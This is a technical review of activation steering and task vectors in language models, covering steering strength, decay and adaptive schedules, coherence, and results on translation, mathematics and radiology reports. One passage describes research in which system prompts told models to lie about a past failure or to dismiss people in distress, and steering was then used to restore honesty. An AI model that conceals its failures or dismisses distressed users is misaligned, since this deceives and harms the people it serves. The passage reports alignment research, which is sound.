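The answer at strength 4 begins "Deserto, il piùo, il piùo' e il più caldo?", which isn't a sentence and contains a non-word, "piùo". A language detector would still accept it as Italian. Perplexity also understates the damage, since it is much better here than with first-step injection (about 25), which produced fluent English. The steered model's perplexity is computed on a good Italian reference answer, not on the text the model writes. A model can assign fairly high probability to each next word of a good answer and still write badly when it has to continue from its own mistakes.

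How strongly a vector can be added before it harms the text depends on the property it controls. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, even low strengths raised perplexity considerably for formal and informal text, while language vectors tolerated high initial strengths if the strength then decreased. A setting that works for one task vector therefore doesn't reliably predict what will work for another.

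### A vector from the end of the prompt, used in mid-sentence

Most methods for extracting task vectors record the model's state at the last prompt token, just before it begins to answer. Adding the same vector at every generated token also applies it in the middle of the answer, where the model may be finishing a word, closing a bracket or choosing a verb.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports an extreme case of this mismatch. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Xie compared the last prompt token of mathematics problems with and without worked examples, picked a direction that was more active with the examples, and added it to Gemma 2 models that received only the problem. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a constant strength of 600 produced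 "Since Since Since". "Since" is a sensible way to begin a solution, but the vector kept promoting it after the model had written it. At a constant strength of 200, the model kept some of its accuracy but did worse than with a decreasing strength.

A written instruction shifts the hidden states at some tokens more than at others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) examined this variation and found distinct patterns, which a constant vector can't reproduce. It proposes using a small probe to estimate from the current hidden state how strongly to steer at that token. The probe learns to do this by imitating the effect of real prompts.

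### Breakdown strengths

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports that in both Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B, injection at all output tokens broke down at the same strength as injection at the last prompt token alone. This seems at first to contradict the idea of accumulation.

The procedure explains part of this. The researchers limited outputs to 32 tokens, a sentence or two, so gradual damage had little time to appear. They defined breakdown as the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted, according to a judge model that agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 samples. A strength that corrupted 40% of outputs would therefore not count as breakdown. The figures are upper limits for short replies and are little guide to a 500-token answer.

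Injections at prompt and output positions seem to make each other worse. The model tolerates a strength of 50 or more when the vector is added only at output tokens. The limit is 5 when the vector is added only at the prompt, and it falls to 3 when the vector is added at output tokens too. This matters for in-context vectors, which researchers usually add at both. One possible reason is that steering the prompt damages the model's representation of the question, so the model has less reliable information to draw on when its output is also steered.

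The same experiments show why a single strength rarely suits all inputs. For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the strength at which the target concept first appeared and computed how much the concept changed the prompt's hidden state. Pairs of prompts with similar changes were no more likely to need similar strengths (a correlation of −0.03). A constant strength high enough for some inputs will therefore be too high for others, and similarity to prompts already tested can't be used to predict which ones.

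### Strength against distortion

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the effects of strength mathematically in a simplified model, which assigns each context a hidden state h and computes token scores as W·h. They assume that training has fitted the data perfectly and that v is the difference between the average states of target contexts and contrasting contexts. The steered probability of token z is then

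P_α(z) = P₀(z)·exp(α·M(z)) / Σ P₀(u)·exp(α·M(u)), summed over all tokens u

P₀ is the probability without steering. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the target contexts minus its average in the contrasting ones, so it measures how typical the token is of the target.

As α grows, a token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and this average keeps rising. Most tokens therefore become more likely up to some strength and less likely beyond it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. An invented example with three possible openings for a letter shows the pattern:

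| Strength | "Hey" (M = 0) | "Dear" (M = 2) | "Greetings" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The model has two plausible formal openings at strength 2, but one word is almost certain at strength 4. M doesn't depend on the context, so at a very high strength the same word would be the most likely at every step, which can lead a model to write "Since Since Since".

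Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a corresponding result for real transformers. As α grows without limit, the token scores approach those of the normalised vector, which do not depend on the prompt. In their experiments with a joy vector, the most likely tokens at a strength of 200 were words such as "happiness" and "laughter". A judge that checks only for joy might pass a string of such words.

They also derive the cost of steering, measured as the increase in cross-entropy (the average of −log P over the correct next tokens). For small strengths it is approximately

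ΔCE ≈ (α²/2) · Σⱼ πⱼ·Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is the frequency of context j and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that may follow it. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost. The target concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve, which flattens once the concept dominates the output. Past that point, extra strength adds damage with little benefit.

Tests on eleven language models mostly confirmed these shapes. The researchers measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and found that it rose roughly quadratically near zero strength and levelled off at high strengths. They added the vector at every prompt position, so the curves show the increase for a single prediction and exclude errors that accumulate when a model reads its own steered text. To choose a constant strength, they suggest finding the point where outputs visibly degenerate, then searching below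 it for the strongest effect that keeps the increase in cross-entropy within a set limit.

### Coherence in long conversations

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured how steering affects the coherence of text that models write themselves. They used system prompts to tell Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest about a past failure or to reply dismissively to people in distress. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion with steering vectors, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait and for coherence.

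Herbster and colleagues built the vectors by averaging hidden states over whole responses, which should suit mid-sentence positions better than a state from the end of the prompt. In single replies by Llama, constant injection and two selective methods all worked. Honesty scores reached about 62–77 and compassion scores 71–78, with coherence at 87 or above. Coherence was high partly because they chose layers and strengths that kept it at 90% or more of the normal level. Constant injection was fragile outside these settings. In the compassion test, coherence collapsed at high strengths in layers above the 30th.

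They then used the settings from the single replies in conversations, with a second copy of the model playing the user. Over ten turns of emotional support, compassion held up under constant injection, but coherence declined. Over five turns about a concealed failure, both honesty and coherence held up. In both tests, constant injection caused the most repetition, measured by the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had already occurred. (Some increase is normal, since unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation grows.)

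A vector strength that is safe for one reply may therefore be too high for ten. The build-up within an attention layer levels off early, so the later decline may be due more to the generated text than to this build-up. Once a model has repeated a phrase, having it in the context makes the model more likely to use it again. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the altered cache, because both grow as the conversation gets longer.

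Constant injection also lowered Llama's scores on three general benchmarks, even at the selected settings. These benchmarks contain ordinary questions that don't require steering towards honesty or compassion, so leaving the vector on when it isn't needed reduces performance.

### Letting the strength decay

The simplest remedy is to reduce the strength as the output gets longer. The linear schedule of Scalena and colleagues harmed fluency less than constant injection at the same initial strength. The quadratic rule, under which harm to fluency grows with the square of the strength, helps explain why. If the strength falls evenly from α to zero, its sum over all steps is half that of a constant α, but the sum of its squares is only about a third as large. This calculation applies to small strengths and treats the steps as independent, which they aren't.

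Xie uses a much steeper schedule:

αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t counts generated tokens from zero, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the first five strengths are 600, 75, 22, 9.4 and 4.8, and the ninth is below 1. After each addition, Xie rescales the hidden state to its original length, so the vector changes only the state's direction.

This schedule kept the model from repeating "Since" in a loop and raised accuracy on GSM8K. The table shows how often the last number in the output was the correct answer.

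| What the model received | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| The problem and the decaying vector | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| The problem and one opening word | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| The problem and eight worked examples | 27.2% | 69.6% |

The vector closes a little over half the gap between giving the model the bare problem and giving it worked examples. Starting the solution with a single word does almost as well ("Since" in the smaller model and "to" in the larger). Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from how the solution begins, as it did with the word "To" in the experiments of Sinii and colleagues. If so, the decay mainly serves to keep the vector from interfering with the rest of the solution.

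Reducing the vector's strength quickly during generation works for properties that the opening of the text can determine. Xie kept the strength constant for tasks such as writing entirely in lowercase, which the model has to get right in every word.

Zhu and Zhu tested a far slower exponential schedule, αₜ = α·exp(−t/128). The strength is still 37% of its initial value after 128 tokens and about 2% after 512. Two decaying schedules can thus differ so much that a result for one doesn't carry over to the other. Neither schedule adjusts to the text, so the strength follows the same curve whether the model switches to the desired language at the third token or still hasn't switched by the thirtieth.

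### Setting the strength by its effect

Dynamic Activation Composition, the adaptive rule of Scalena and colleagues, measures at each step how much the vector would change the next-token prediction. If it would change little, the rule adds little. A step works as follows:

1. The model predicts the next token without the vector (p⁰) and with the vector at strength 2 (pᐩ).
2. From each prediction, the rule keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, p_top. It merges the two sets into one set, Q.
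3. It rescales both predictions so that the probabilities within Q sum to one.
4. It sets the strength for this step to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rescaled predictions, with a maximum of 2:

αᵢ = min{ Σ p̃⁰(t)·log(p̃⁰(t) / p̃ᐩ(t)), 2 }, summed over all t in Q

Suppose the model is about to begin its answer about deserts, and p_top is 0.5. Without the vector, "Two" has a probability of 0.60 and "Due" 0.01. With the vector at strength 2, "Two" has 0.05 and "Due" 0.70. "Two" alone reaches the threshold in the first prediction and "Due" alone in the second, so Q contains just these two words. Rescaling gives 0.984 and 0.016 without the vector, and 0.067 and 0.933 with it. The divergence is

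0.984·log(0.984/0.067) + 0.016·log(0.016/0.933) ≈ 2.65 − 0.07 = 2.58

This exceeds the maximum, so the rule uses a strength of 2.

Suppose that a few words later the model has written "Due tipi di biomi desertici". Without the vector, "sono" ("are") has a probability of 0.45 and "includono" ("include") 0.30. With the vector, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The same calculation gives a divergence, and so a strength, of about 0.20. If a single token had more than half the probability in both predictions, Q would contain only that token and the strength would be zero.

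The measured strengths follow this pattern. When Scalena and colleagues steered Mistral towards unsafe answers in another language, with a separate strength for each property, the average strength fell sharply after the first few generated tokens. The strength for language dropped once the model had written a few complete words in the target language, and the strength for unsafe content dropped once it had begun to comply with the request. The size of the initial peak depends on the threshold, p_top. A higher p_top admits many tokens that are improbable in both predictions, which lowers the divergence. The researchers found 0.5 to work best.

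They also compared the rule with the simpler schedules while steering for a language and either unsafe or informal text at the same time. The rule gave the best balance between control and fluency in most cases, even though the researchers had picked the best strength for each competing schedule. Unlike a decreasing schedule, it doesn't require users to guess the right strength in advance, though they still have to choose p_top and the maximum.

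However, divergence measures how much the vector changes the prediction, not whether the change is an improvement. A vector that keeps promoting "Since" in mid-sentence would produce a large divergence at every step, and the rule would then increase the steering. The rule may work well here partly because Scalena and colleagues compute a new vector for each generation step, which avoids much of this mismatch. It may not work as well with a function vector that stays fixed. The rule also takes more computation, since it needs an unsteered and a strongly steered prediction before the actual one.

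### Pushing only when the state falls short

Another group of methods looks at the hidden state itself and corrects it only if the property is missing or weak. In their comparison of schedules, Zhu and Zhu include a rule of this kind, Adaptive Activation Steering, with a strength of

cₜ = 12·(1 − p(hₜ))

where p(hₜ) is a probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the current state expresses the target. A state with an estimate of 0.1 receives a strength of 10.8, and one with 0.9 receives 1.2. The push becomes small but stops entirely only at an estimate of 1.

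The two selective methods of Herbster and colleagues leave satisfactory states untouched. Let v̂ be the steering direction scaled to length 1. The projection ρ = h·v̂ then measures how far the state lies in that direction. A classifier trained on good and bad responses supplies a boundary m. If ρ is at or above m, neither method does anything. Below it, they apply

Steer-to-Target-Projection: h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v̂

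Steer-to-Mirror-Projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)·v̂

The first moves every deficient state to the same target s, which the researchers set relative to the average projection of good responses. The second reflects the state across the boundary when α is 1, so the size of the correction depends on the size of the shortfall. With an invented boundary of 1, a target of 5 and α = 1, three tokens would change as follows, compared with a constant push of 6:

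| Projection before | After constant push | After steering to target | After mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The constant push moves all three tokens by the same amount, so it raises the third to 9 even though that token was already fine. Steering to a target avoids this, but it treats tokens just below and just above the boundary very differently. A projection of 0.8 jumps to 5, while one of 1.1 would stay at 1.1. Mirroring barely moves tokens near the boundary, but the token that started with the lowest projection ends up with the highest.

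In the long conversations, mirroring and steering to a target both kept the trait in Llama's replies and kept the replies coherent. Mirroring produced the least repetition, close to that of an unsteered honest model in the honesty test. Steering to a target produced more repetition than mirroring but less than constant injection. Both methods also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than constant injection, so they need less exact tuning.

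These methods depend on a boundary that separates states needing correction from those that don't. When Herbster and colleagues ran general benchmarks with honesty steering on Llama, ordinary questions had projections near or below the boundary even though they weren't dishonest. Steering to a target therefore pushed many tokens that needed no correction, and general ability suffered. Mirroring did less damage because it changes borderline states only slightly. With a task vector for summarization, the method would have to judge from one hidden state whether a half-written summary is still good, which is much harder than detecting a tone.

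### What the falling strength shows

The sharp fall in the adaptive strength fits the view that the generated text sustains the property. In Scalena and colleagues' formula, the unsteered model predicts the next token from the question and the text so far. If its prediction agrees with the steered model's, the existing text is enough to maintain the property for that token.

A single injection might not have been enough. The model wrote those words under several steps of strong steering, and with vectors of the same kind, injecting only at the first step almost never changed the language. The fall shows that steering becomes less necessary after a successful start, but that start may take five tokens. Zhu and Zhu found a similar difference on their tasks, where injecting at five positions generally gave more control than injecting at one.

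Divergence can also be low because the vector has lost its effect. Scalena and colleagues recompute the vector at every step, so the later vectors may do less. An average can also hide late increases in individual answers. As Zhu and Zhu point out, the rule doesn't force the strength to fall steadily. If an answer drifts back towards English in its third paragraph, the rule can respond, which a method that stopped after the first few tokens couldn't do.

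How often such lapses occur will depend on what else is in the context. An English question does little to turn an answer that is already in Italian back to English. Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, used system prompts that called for dishonesty or coldness throughout. They steered continuously because earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects the first few output tokens. They didn't test a brief injection, so the steered behavior might have persisted after one even with those prompts.

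A direct test would run the adaptive rule for the first 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens, switch it off, and score the rest of the answer in windows. The shortest steering period that yields later scores matching those of uninterrupted steering would show how many tokens must be steered before the text alone can sustain the property.

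## Do the vectors work for translation, summaries, reasoning and long reports?

The text a model has already written helps it keep to a language or tone, but helps it much less with getting the content right. The first words of an Italian reply help keep the rest in Italian, but they don't make it a correct translation. A translation needs a suitable word at nearly every step, a summary has to mention the right people and events, and one wrong number can spoil a mathematical solution.

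In the most direct test on such tasks, vectors closed only about a quarter of the gap between the bare query and in-context learning. Vectors trained on reference answers did better, but that training uses far more information than a handful of examples in a prompt.

### A vector computed from the current state

Kwon and colleagues run a query through the model twice, once with about 30 examples in the prompt and once without. Call the hidden states after the last layer h_icl and h_zs. The ideal vector is the difference between them:

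v(x) = h_icl(x) − h_zs(x)

Adding it to the zero-shot state would reproduce the ICL prediction exactly. But computing it for a new query means processing the examples again, which is the cost that task vectors should avoid. Kwon and colleagues therefore estimate it from the zero-shot state alone, as v(x) ≈ W·h_zs(x). To find the matrix W, they record both states for 256 unlabelled queries and minimise

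Σⱼ ‖h_icl(xⱼ) − h_zs(xⱼ) − W·h_zs(xⱼ)‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty (here λ = 5) that keeps W small. It has an exact solution, so W can be computed directly, without gradual training. Kwon and colleagues also prove that the divergence from ICL's predictions is at most a constant times the square root of the average squared error in the hidden states.

Suppose hidden states were single numbers. Two recorded queries have states 1 and 2, and the examples shift them by 0.5 and 1. Ignoring the penalty, the best map is W = 0.5, so a new query with a state of 3 receives a shift of 1.5. A state of 10 would receive a shift of 5, even if it came from a part of the text where the examples change nothing.

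With real hidden states, one can rewrite the solution as

W·h = Σⱼ cⱼ(h)·[h_icl(xⱼ) − h_zs(xⱼ)]

The weights cⱼ depend on how the current state h compares with the recorded states. The result is always a mixture of recorded shifts, so it depends heavily on where in the text the researchers recorded them.

On classification with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the linear map W closed about 62% of the gap between zero-shot and ICL accuracy, much more than the older vectors did. Replacing W with a small neural network raised accuracy from 75.2% to 77.7%.

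Kwon and colleagues also tested answers several tokens long. They gave the model 30 lists of six random numbers, each with a value computed by a hidden linear rule, and asked for the value of a new list. The model wrote the value digit by digit, and the researchers applied the map at every step. The mean squared error was 5.13 with the map, 5.97 with a Hendel-style vector and 3.97 with ICL.

These errors are less impressive when compared with a trivial strategy. Given how Kwon and colleagues drew the numbers, a model that always answered zero would have an expected error of 6. In a second version with a more complicated rule, always answering zero would give an expected error of 3, which beats the map (3.45) and even ICL (3.33). The test therefore gives little evidence that a vector can carry a calculation.

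### Where to learn the map and where to apply it

For longer text, Kwon and colleagues tested all four combinations of two ways to record the shifts and two ways to apply the map on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They recorded the shifts either only where the model is about to begin its answer or at every position in answers it writes with the examples in its prompt. They applied the map either only to the first token or at every step.

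The tasks were English-to-French translation (WMT14), one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum) and school math problems (GSM8K), where the examples include written reasoning. BLEU scores the translations, and ROUGE-1 scores the summaries by the individual words they share with a reference. The figures are averages over three sets of examples.

| Map learned from | Map applied at | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
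|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map, query only | – | 28.35 | 22.89 | 22.33% |
| No map, examples in prompt | – | 35.68 | 36.12 | 49.67% |
| First position | First position | 30.46 | 26.01 | 20.44% |
| All positions | First position | 30.11 | 25.81 | 20.44% |
| All positions | All positions | 29.90 | 25.85 | 28.56% |
| First position | All positions | 17.17 | 20.99 | 1.56% |

The best combination for each task closes this share of the gap between the bare query and ICL:

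- Translation: (30.46 − 28.35) / (35.68 − 28.35) ≈ 29%
- Summaries: (26.01 − 22.89) / (36.12 − 22.89) ≈ 24%
- Mathematics: (28.56 − 22.33) / (49.67 − 22.33) ≈ 23%

These figures are less than half the 62% in classification, and they are slightly inflated because they come from whichever combination scored highest on the test.

Kwon and colleagues inject the vector after the last attention layer, so a vector at the first position can affect the rest of the answer only through the choice of the first token. The gains of 2.1 BLEU points and 3.1 ROUGE points in the third row must therefore come entirely from that choice. Applying the map at every later token too did not further improve results on either task.

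A French first word could help some translations, because LLaMA-3.1-8B is a base model and, without examples, may begin with a comment or repeat the English sentence. This is a guess, since Kwon and colleagues don't print any outputs, but it would explain why the gain is small. For the summaries, the examples probably teach the model to write one sentence and stop, and a better first word can't do much to make it stop.

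On mathematics, by contrast, changing only the first token gave 20.44% accuracy, slightly below the bare query, though the difference could be due to chance. Xie had raised accuracy considerably with a single opening word such as "Since" or "To", as had Sinii and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues' map instead approximates how the model begins after seeing examples. That may often be with a name or number from the problem, which does less to start a chain of reasoning.

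The gain in mathematics came from the later steps. The map learned from all positions scored 20.44% when Kwon and colleagues applied it once and 28.56% when they applied it throughout. The runs differed only in injection schedule, so the later injections added about 8 points. The higher score is still 21 points below ICL. In ICL, every layer can attend to the prompt examples at every step, while the map only corrects the final state, after the model has done its reasoning for that token.

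The last row of the table shows how badly every-step injection can fail. A map learned only from first positions returns mixtures of shifts that help the model begin an answer, and it still returns them mid-sentence, where they no longer fit. Xie's vector similarly made a model write "Since Since Since", but that vector was constant. Here the vector changes with the hidden state at every step, and the output still deteriorates. Recomputing the vector is evidently not enough if the map was not learned from the kind of state it is applied to.

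Accuracy in mathematics fell from 22.3% to 1.6%, while the summaries lost only about 2 ROUGE-1 points. ROUGE-1 counts every correct word, even in a damaged sentence, whereas a mathematical solution is marked correct only if its final number is right.

### Radiology reports

Chest X-ray reports consist mostly of routine phrases such as "the lungs are clear", while a few words, such as "pneumothorax" (air around a lung), determine the diagnosis. Ordinary training counts every token equally, so the routine phrases dominate it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, argue that this is why vectors that work for short medical questions do poorly on reports.

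They tested two models that take both images and text as input, LLaVA-Med and QoQ-Med, on two collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. They capped outputs at 128 new tokens. Judging from the length differences they report, the reference reports average only about 51 and 45 words, so these "long-form" reports are short paragraphs.

The static method in their comparison, LIVE, learns one vector for each layer by imitating the model when it has example reports in its prompt. It adds the same vectors at every token, h′ = h + v. Wu and colleagues' own method, DIVE, computes the addition from the current hidden state:

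h′ = h + W_up·σ(W_down·h)

W_down reduces the state to 16 numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to full size. The added vector depends on the state, so it can change if the report drifts away from the training texts.

DIVE also gives more weight in training to the tokens that matter most. For LLaVA-Med, Wu and colleagues count each token that names a finding eight times and the end marker five times. For example, in a 60-token report with five finding tokens and one end marker, this raises the findings' share of the training signal from 8% to 40% and the end marker's share from 2% to 5%.

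Two scores, both from 0 to 100, measure the clinical content of the generated reports. RadGraph F1 compares the anatomical and clinical items in a report, and the relations between them, with those in the reference. CheXbert F1 compares the two reports on 14 labels, mostly diseases and other abnormalities.

| Model and X-rays | Measure | Image and instruction only | With example reports | Static vectors (LIVE) | DIVE |
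|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph | 11.3 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| | CheXbert | 34.2 | 41.9 | 16.0 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Med, CheXpert Plus | RadGraph | 4.8 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| | CheXbert | 24.6 | 32.1 | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| QoQ-Med, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph | 8.6 | 15.8 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| | CheXbert | 36.5 | 46.0 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| QoQ-Med, CheXpert Plus | RadGraph | 10.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
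| | CheXbert | 35.3 | 18.4 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

Despite the argument against them, the static vectors raised the RadGraph score in all four settings, and in three they beat the example reports they were trained to imitate. On MIMIC-CXR, however, they lowered the CheXbert score in both models, by more than half in LLaVA-Med. A report can presumably gain on RadGraph by getting many routine statements right while missing the disease.

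Wu and colleagues give one such case, an X-ray with a large collection of fluid around the right lung. With static vectors, the model wrote that the lungs were clear and there was no fluid. It then wrote that the left shoulder was slightly elevated and the right slightly depressed, and repeated the pattern for the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs. Of its 14 findings, 2 matched the reference. DIVE identified the fluid, and 5 of its 8 findings matched, though it also reported a mildly enlarged heart when the heart was normal. One selected example can't show how common such loops are.

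LIVE and DIVE differ in several respects, so Wu and colleagues also trained a static version with DIVE's weighted objective. For LLaVA-Med on CheXpert Plus, it reached a CheXbert score of 26.8, against 43.6 for the full DIVE method. A state-dependent version that weighted all tokens equally reached 30.7. The extra weight on decisive words therefore did little for a static vector, and adapting to the state without that weight did not produce the full gain.

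Some of DIVE's advantage may be due to its size. For LLaVA-Med, it has 8.4 million trained parameters, while a single fixed vector at each of the same places would have about 262,000. DIVE is also trained on 1,000 reference reports. Its scores show what a trained intervention can do, but not how much of the information in a few example reports fits into a vector.

### Stopping at the right length

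Wu and colleagues found that ending a report at the right point needed training of its own. They added DIVE's components to LLaVA-Med one at a time and compared the length of each report with its reference:

| Version | Words, MIMIC-CXR | Difference from reference | Within five words | Words, CheXpert Plus | Difference from reference | Within five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 78.1 | +26.8 | 6.6% | 29.8 | −15.1 | 24.1% |
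| State-dependent vectors | 83.2 | +31.9 | 7.0% | 28.4 | −16.5 | 23.5% |
| Plus extra weight on findings | 74.8 | +23.5 | 9.3% | 31.7 | −13.2 | 26.5% |
| Plus end marker, normal weight | 75.0 | +23.7 | 8.0% | 33.9 | −11.0 | 27.5% |
| Plus end marker, five times the weight | 46.3 | −5.0 | 23.4% | 45.1 | +0.3 | 29.5% |

The unsteered model wrote too much on one dataset and too little on the other, and adding the vectors made both errors slightly worse. Only the extra weight on the end marker brought the average lengths close to the references. Wu and colleagues also found that versions without training on the marker gave it little probability around the point where the reference report stops, while the trained versions showed a clear peak there.

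Average length can make this look more precise than it is, because reports that are too long and reports that are too short cancel out. On CheXpert Plus, the final version's reports are only 0.3 words too long on average, but the typical report still differs from its reference length by 19 words, hardly better than the 20 without steering. On MIMIC-CXR, the typical difference fell from 30 words to 17, but 45% of reports now end more than five words early, compared with 8% before.

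QoQ-Med didn't learn when to stop from the example reports either. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrote an average of 127.9 tokens both without examples and with 32 of them. The limit was 128, so nearly every output must have reached it, and we don't know how long the model would have continued. A vector that imitated ICL perfectly would have had the same fault. DIVE averaged 84.8 tokens because its training also included real reports and their endings.

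Training the model to stop may have made the content somewhat less accurate. On MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med's RadGraph score was 22.0 with extra weight on findings alone, and it fell to 17.9 when Wu and colleagues included the end marker at normal weight. The reports were no shorter at this stage, so shorter reports don't explain the drop. The new target seems to have interfered with the content in some other way.

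### Vectors trained on correct answers

DIVE combines a new kind of vector with a new training objective. A simpler approach keeps the single vector and uses training to find the best one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, add a vector θ to a frozen model and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(y | x, θ)

where x is a query without examples and y its correct answer. For an answer of several tokens, they average the log-probability over the tokens, so the later ones count as well, as they did in Bao and colleagues' training.

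On seven short-answer tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the learned vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy when added in the middle layer. Hendel-style and function vectors reached 37.8% and 37.3% in the same place, and ICL with eight examples reached just under 80%. The learned vectors still reached 78.4% when trained for the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, while Hendel-style and function vectors fell below 3% at that position.

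So a single vector can hold more than extraction usually puts into it, and many weak results for task vectors may be due to the extraction method rather than the limits of a vector. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the learned vectors come from up to several hundred labelled queries.

Injecting vectors in more places didn't always help. Learned vectors at every fourth layer raised the average to 86.4%, but injecting at several layers and the last five prompt positions together lowered it to 51.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to overfitting on the simplest tasks, such as capitalisation.

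The test of multi-token answers used questions that offer a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, such as one film today or two in a week. The aim was to make the model choose the immediate reward, and a judge model rated the answers from 0 to 10. The learned vector scored higher than both the extracted vectors and ICL in Llama-3.1-8B and several other models.

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about long text. The judge's instructions give 10 points for choosing the immediate reward and 0 for choosing the delayed one or replying irrelevantly, so a reply can get full marks by naming the immediate reward. The task is more like two-way classification than translation.

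Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests why classification is so much easier. They converted vectors from a late layer of Llama-3-8B into words and found "positive" and "negative" in various spellings for a sentiment task. Vectors from an early layer produced unrelated fragments, but later layers largely rotated them towards the same label words. Vectors for two tasks that share the labels "true" and "false" also resembled each other. In classification, much of a vector's effect can evidently come from making a few words more likely. Translations and summaries have no such short list of words, because the right words differ for every input.

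### What a single vector can express

Most studies use narrow tasks, so they can't show how often one vector is enough. For *One Task Vector is not Enough* (2025), Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina built a much broader collection of 3,096 tasks, including rewriting, classifying, editing and describing. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and used language models to write at least 30 input–output pairs for each.

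For each test, they built a Hendel-style vector from seven examples at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and injected it once, at the end of a new query. The model then wrote its whole answer. A judge model scored format (whether the answer was the right type) and correctness separately, each from 0 to 10.

Layer 15 performed best on a sample of 1,000 tasks, but even there average correctness was below 3, and only a small subset of tasks worked well. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model often identifies the type of task, such as choosing a category, but fails to retrieve what the categories stand for.

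Some of the successful outputs are longer than one word. Asked to translate "The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future", the model paraphrased the sentence in English when it had no vector. With the vector, it wrote "Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique." This says "this book" instead of "the novel", but otherwise matches the translation the model produced when given examples. One injection at the start was enough to produce a complete French sentence, whereas Scalena and colleagues' Italian vector produced only one Italian word.

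In a different kind of failure, the model repeated the input instead of doing the task. Given examples, it labeled each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark" as a fruit, a writing instrument or an animal. Given the vector instead, it only listed the items again in several orders. With the vector, it also copied "We love to travel in the summer" unchanged when the task was to mark the parts of speech.

In a translation, each French word the model writes makes another French word more likely. To mark parts of speech, however, the model has to alternate between copying a word and naming its type, and determine at each step which comes next. If it copies two words in a row, the text so far makes more copying likely.

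Tikhonov and colleagues tested this idea with 100 car descriptions that the model had to convert into JSON, a structured data format. Each output lists the colour, city and model of the car in that order. They compared a single vector from the arrow with what they call sub-task vectors, which are hidden states from matching places in the last example's output. To help the model predict the colour, for instance, they inserted the state from the punctuation just before the colour in the example. The table gives the average probability of the correct token:

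| Token to predict | No vector | One vector from the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference at any point. The sub-task vectors helped everywhere, without simply copying the example's answer. In one case, a state that preceded "green" in the example led the model to write "red", the correct colour of the new car. The state therefore contained something like an instruction to give the colour.

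Repeating the single vector at every step may not have worked either. In the one example for which Tikhonov and colleagues print all the combinations, the arrow's state didn't produce the right next token at any position in the output. This is only one example on one model, but it suggests that the vector never contained the missing information.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes a theoretical reason for such limits. Its conjecture is that an injected task vector acts like a single example, blended from the examples in the original prompt. The argument starts from simplified transformers with linear attention. If the columns of X and Y hold the inputs and outputs of the examples, and β holds the blending weights, the model ends up applying the map

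W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

to the query. This matrix has rank one, which means that its output always lies along a single direction, Yβ, whatever the query.

A rank-one map generally can't turn x into y and also y into x, as a task requires when it asks for the opposite case of a letter ("a → A, B → b"). All outputs of a rank-one map lie along the same direction, so y = c·x for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1, and the map can only copy its input or negate it.

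Tests on Llama-7B fit this prediction. The task vector scored 91% at changing lowercase letters to capitals and 99% at the reverse. When the prompt mixed the two directions, the vector scored 55%, while ICL stayed at 100%. For translation between English and French words, the vector scored 84% and 70% in the separate directions and 35% in the mixture, where ICL scored only 54%. The exceptions were copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, against 83% for ICL), which correspond roughly to c = 1 and c = −1.

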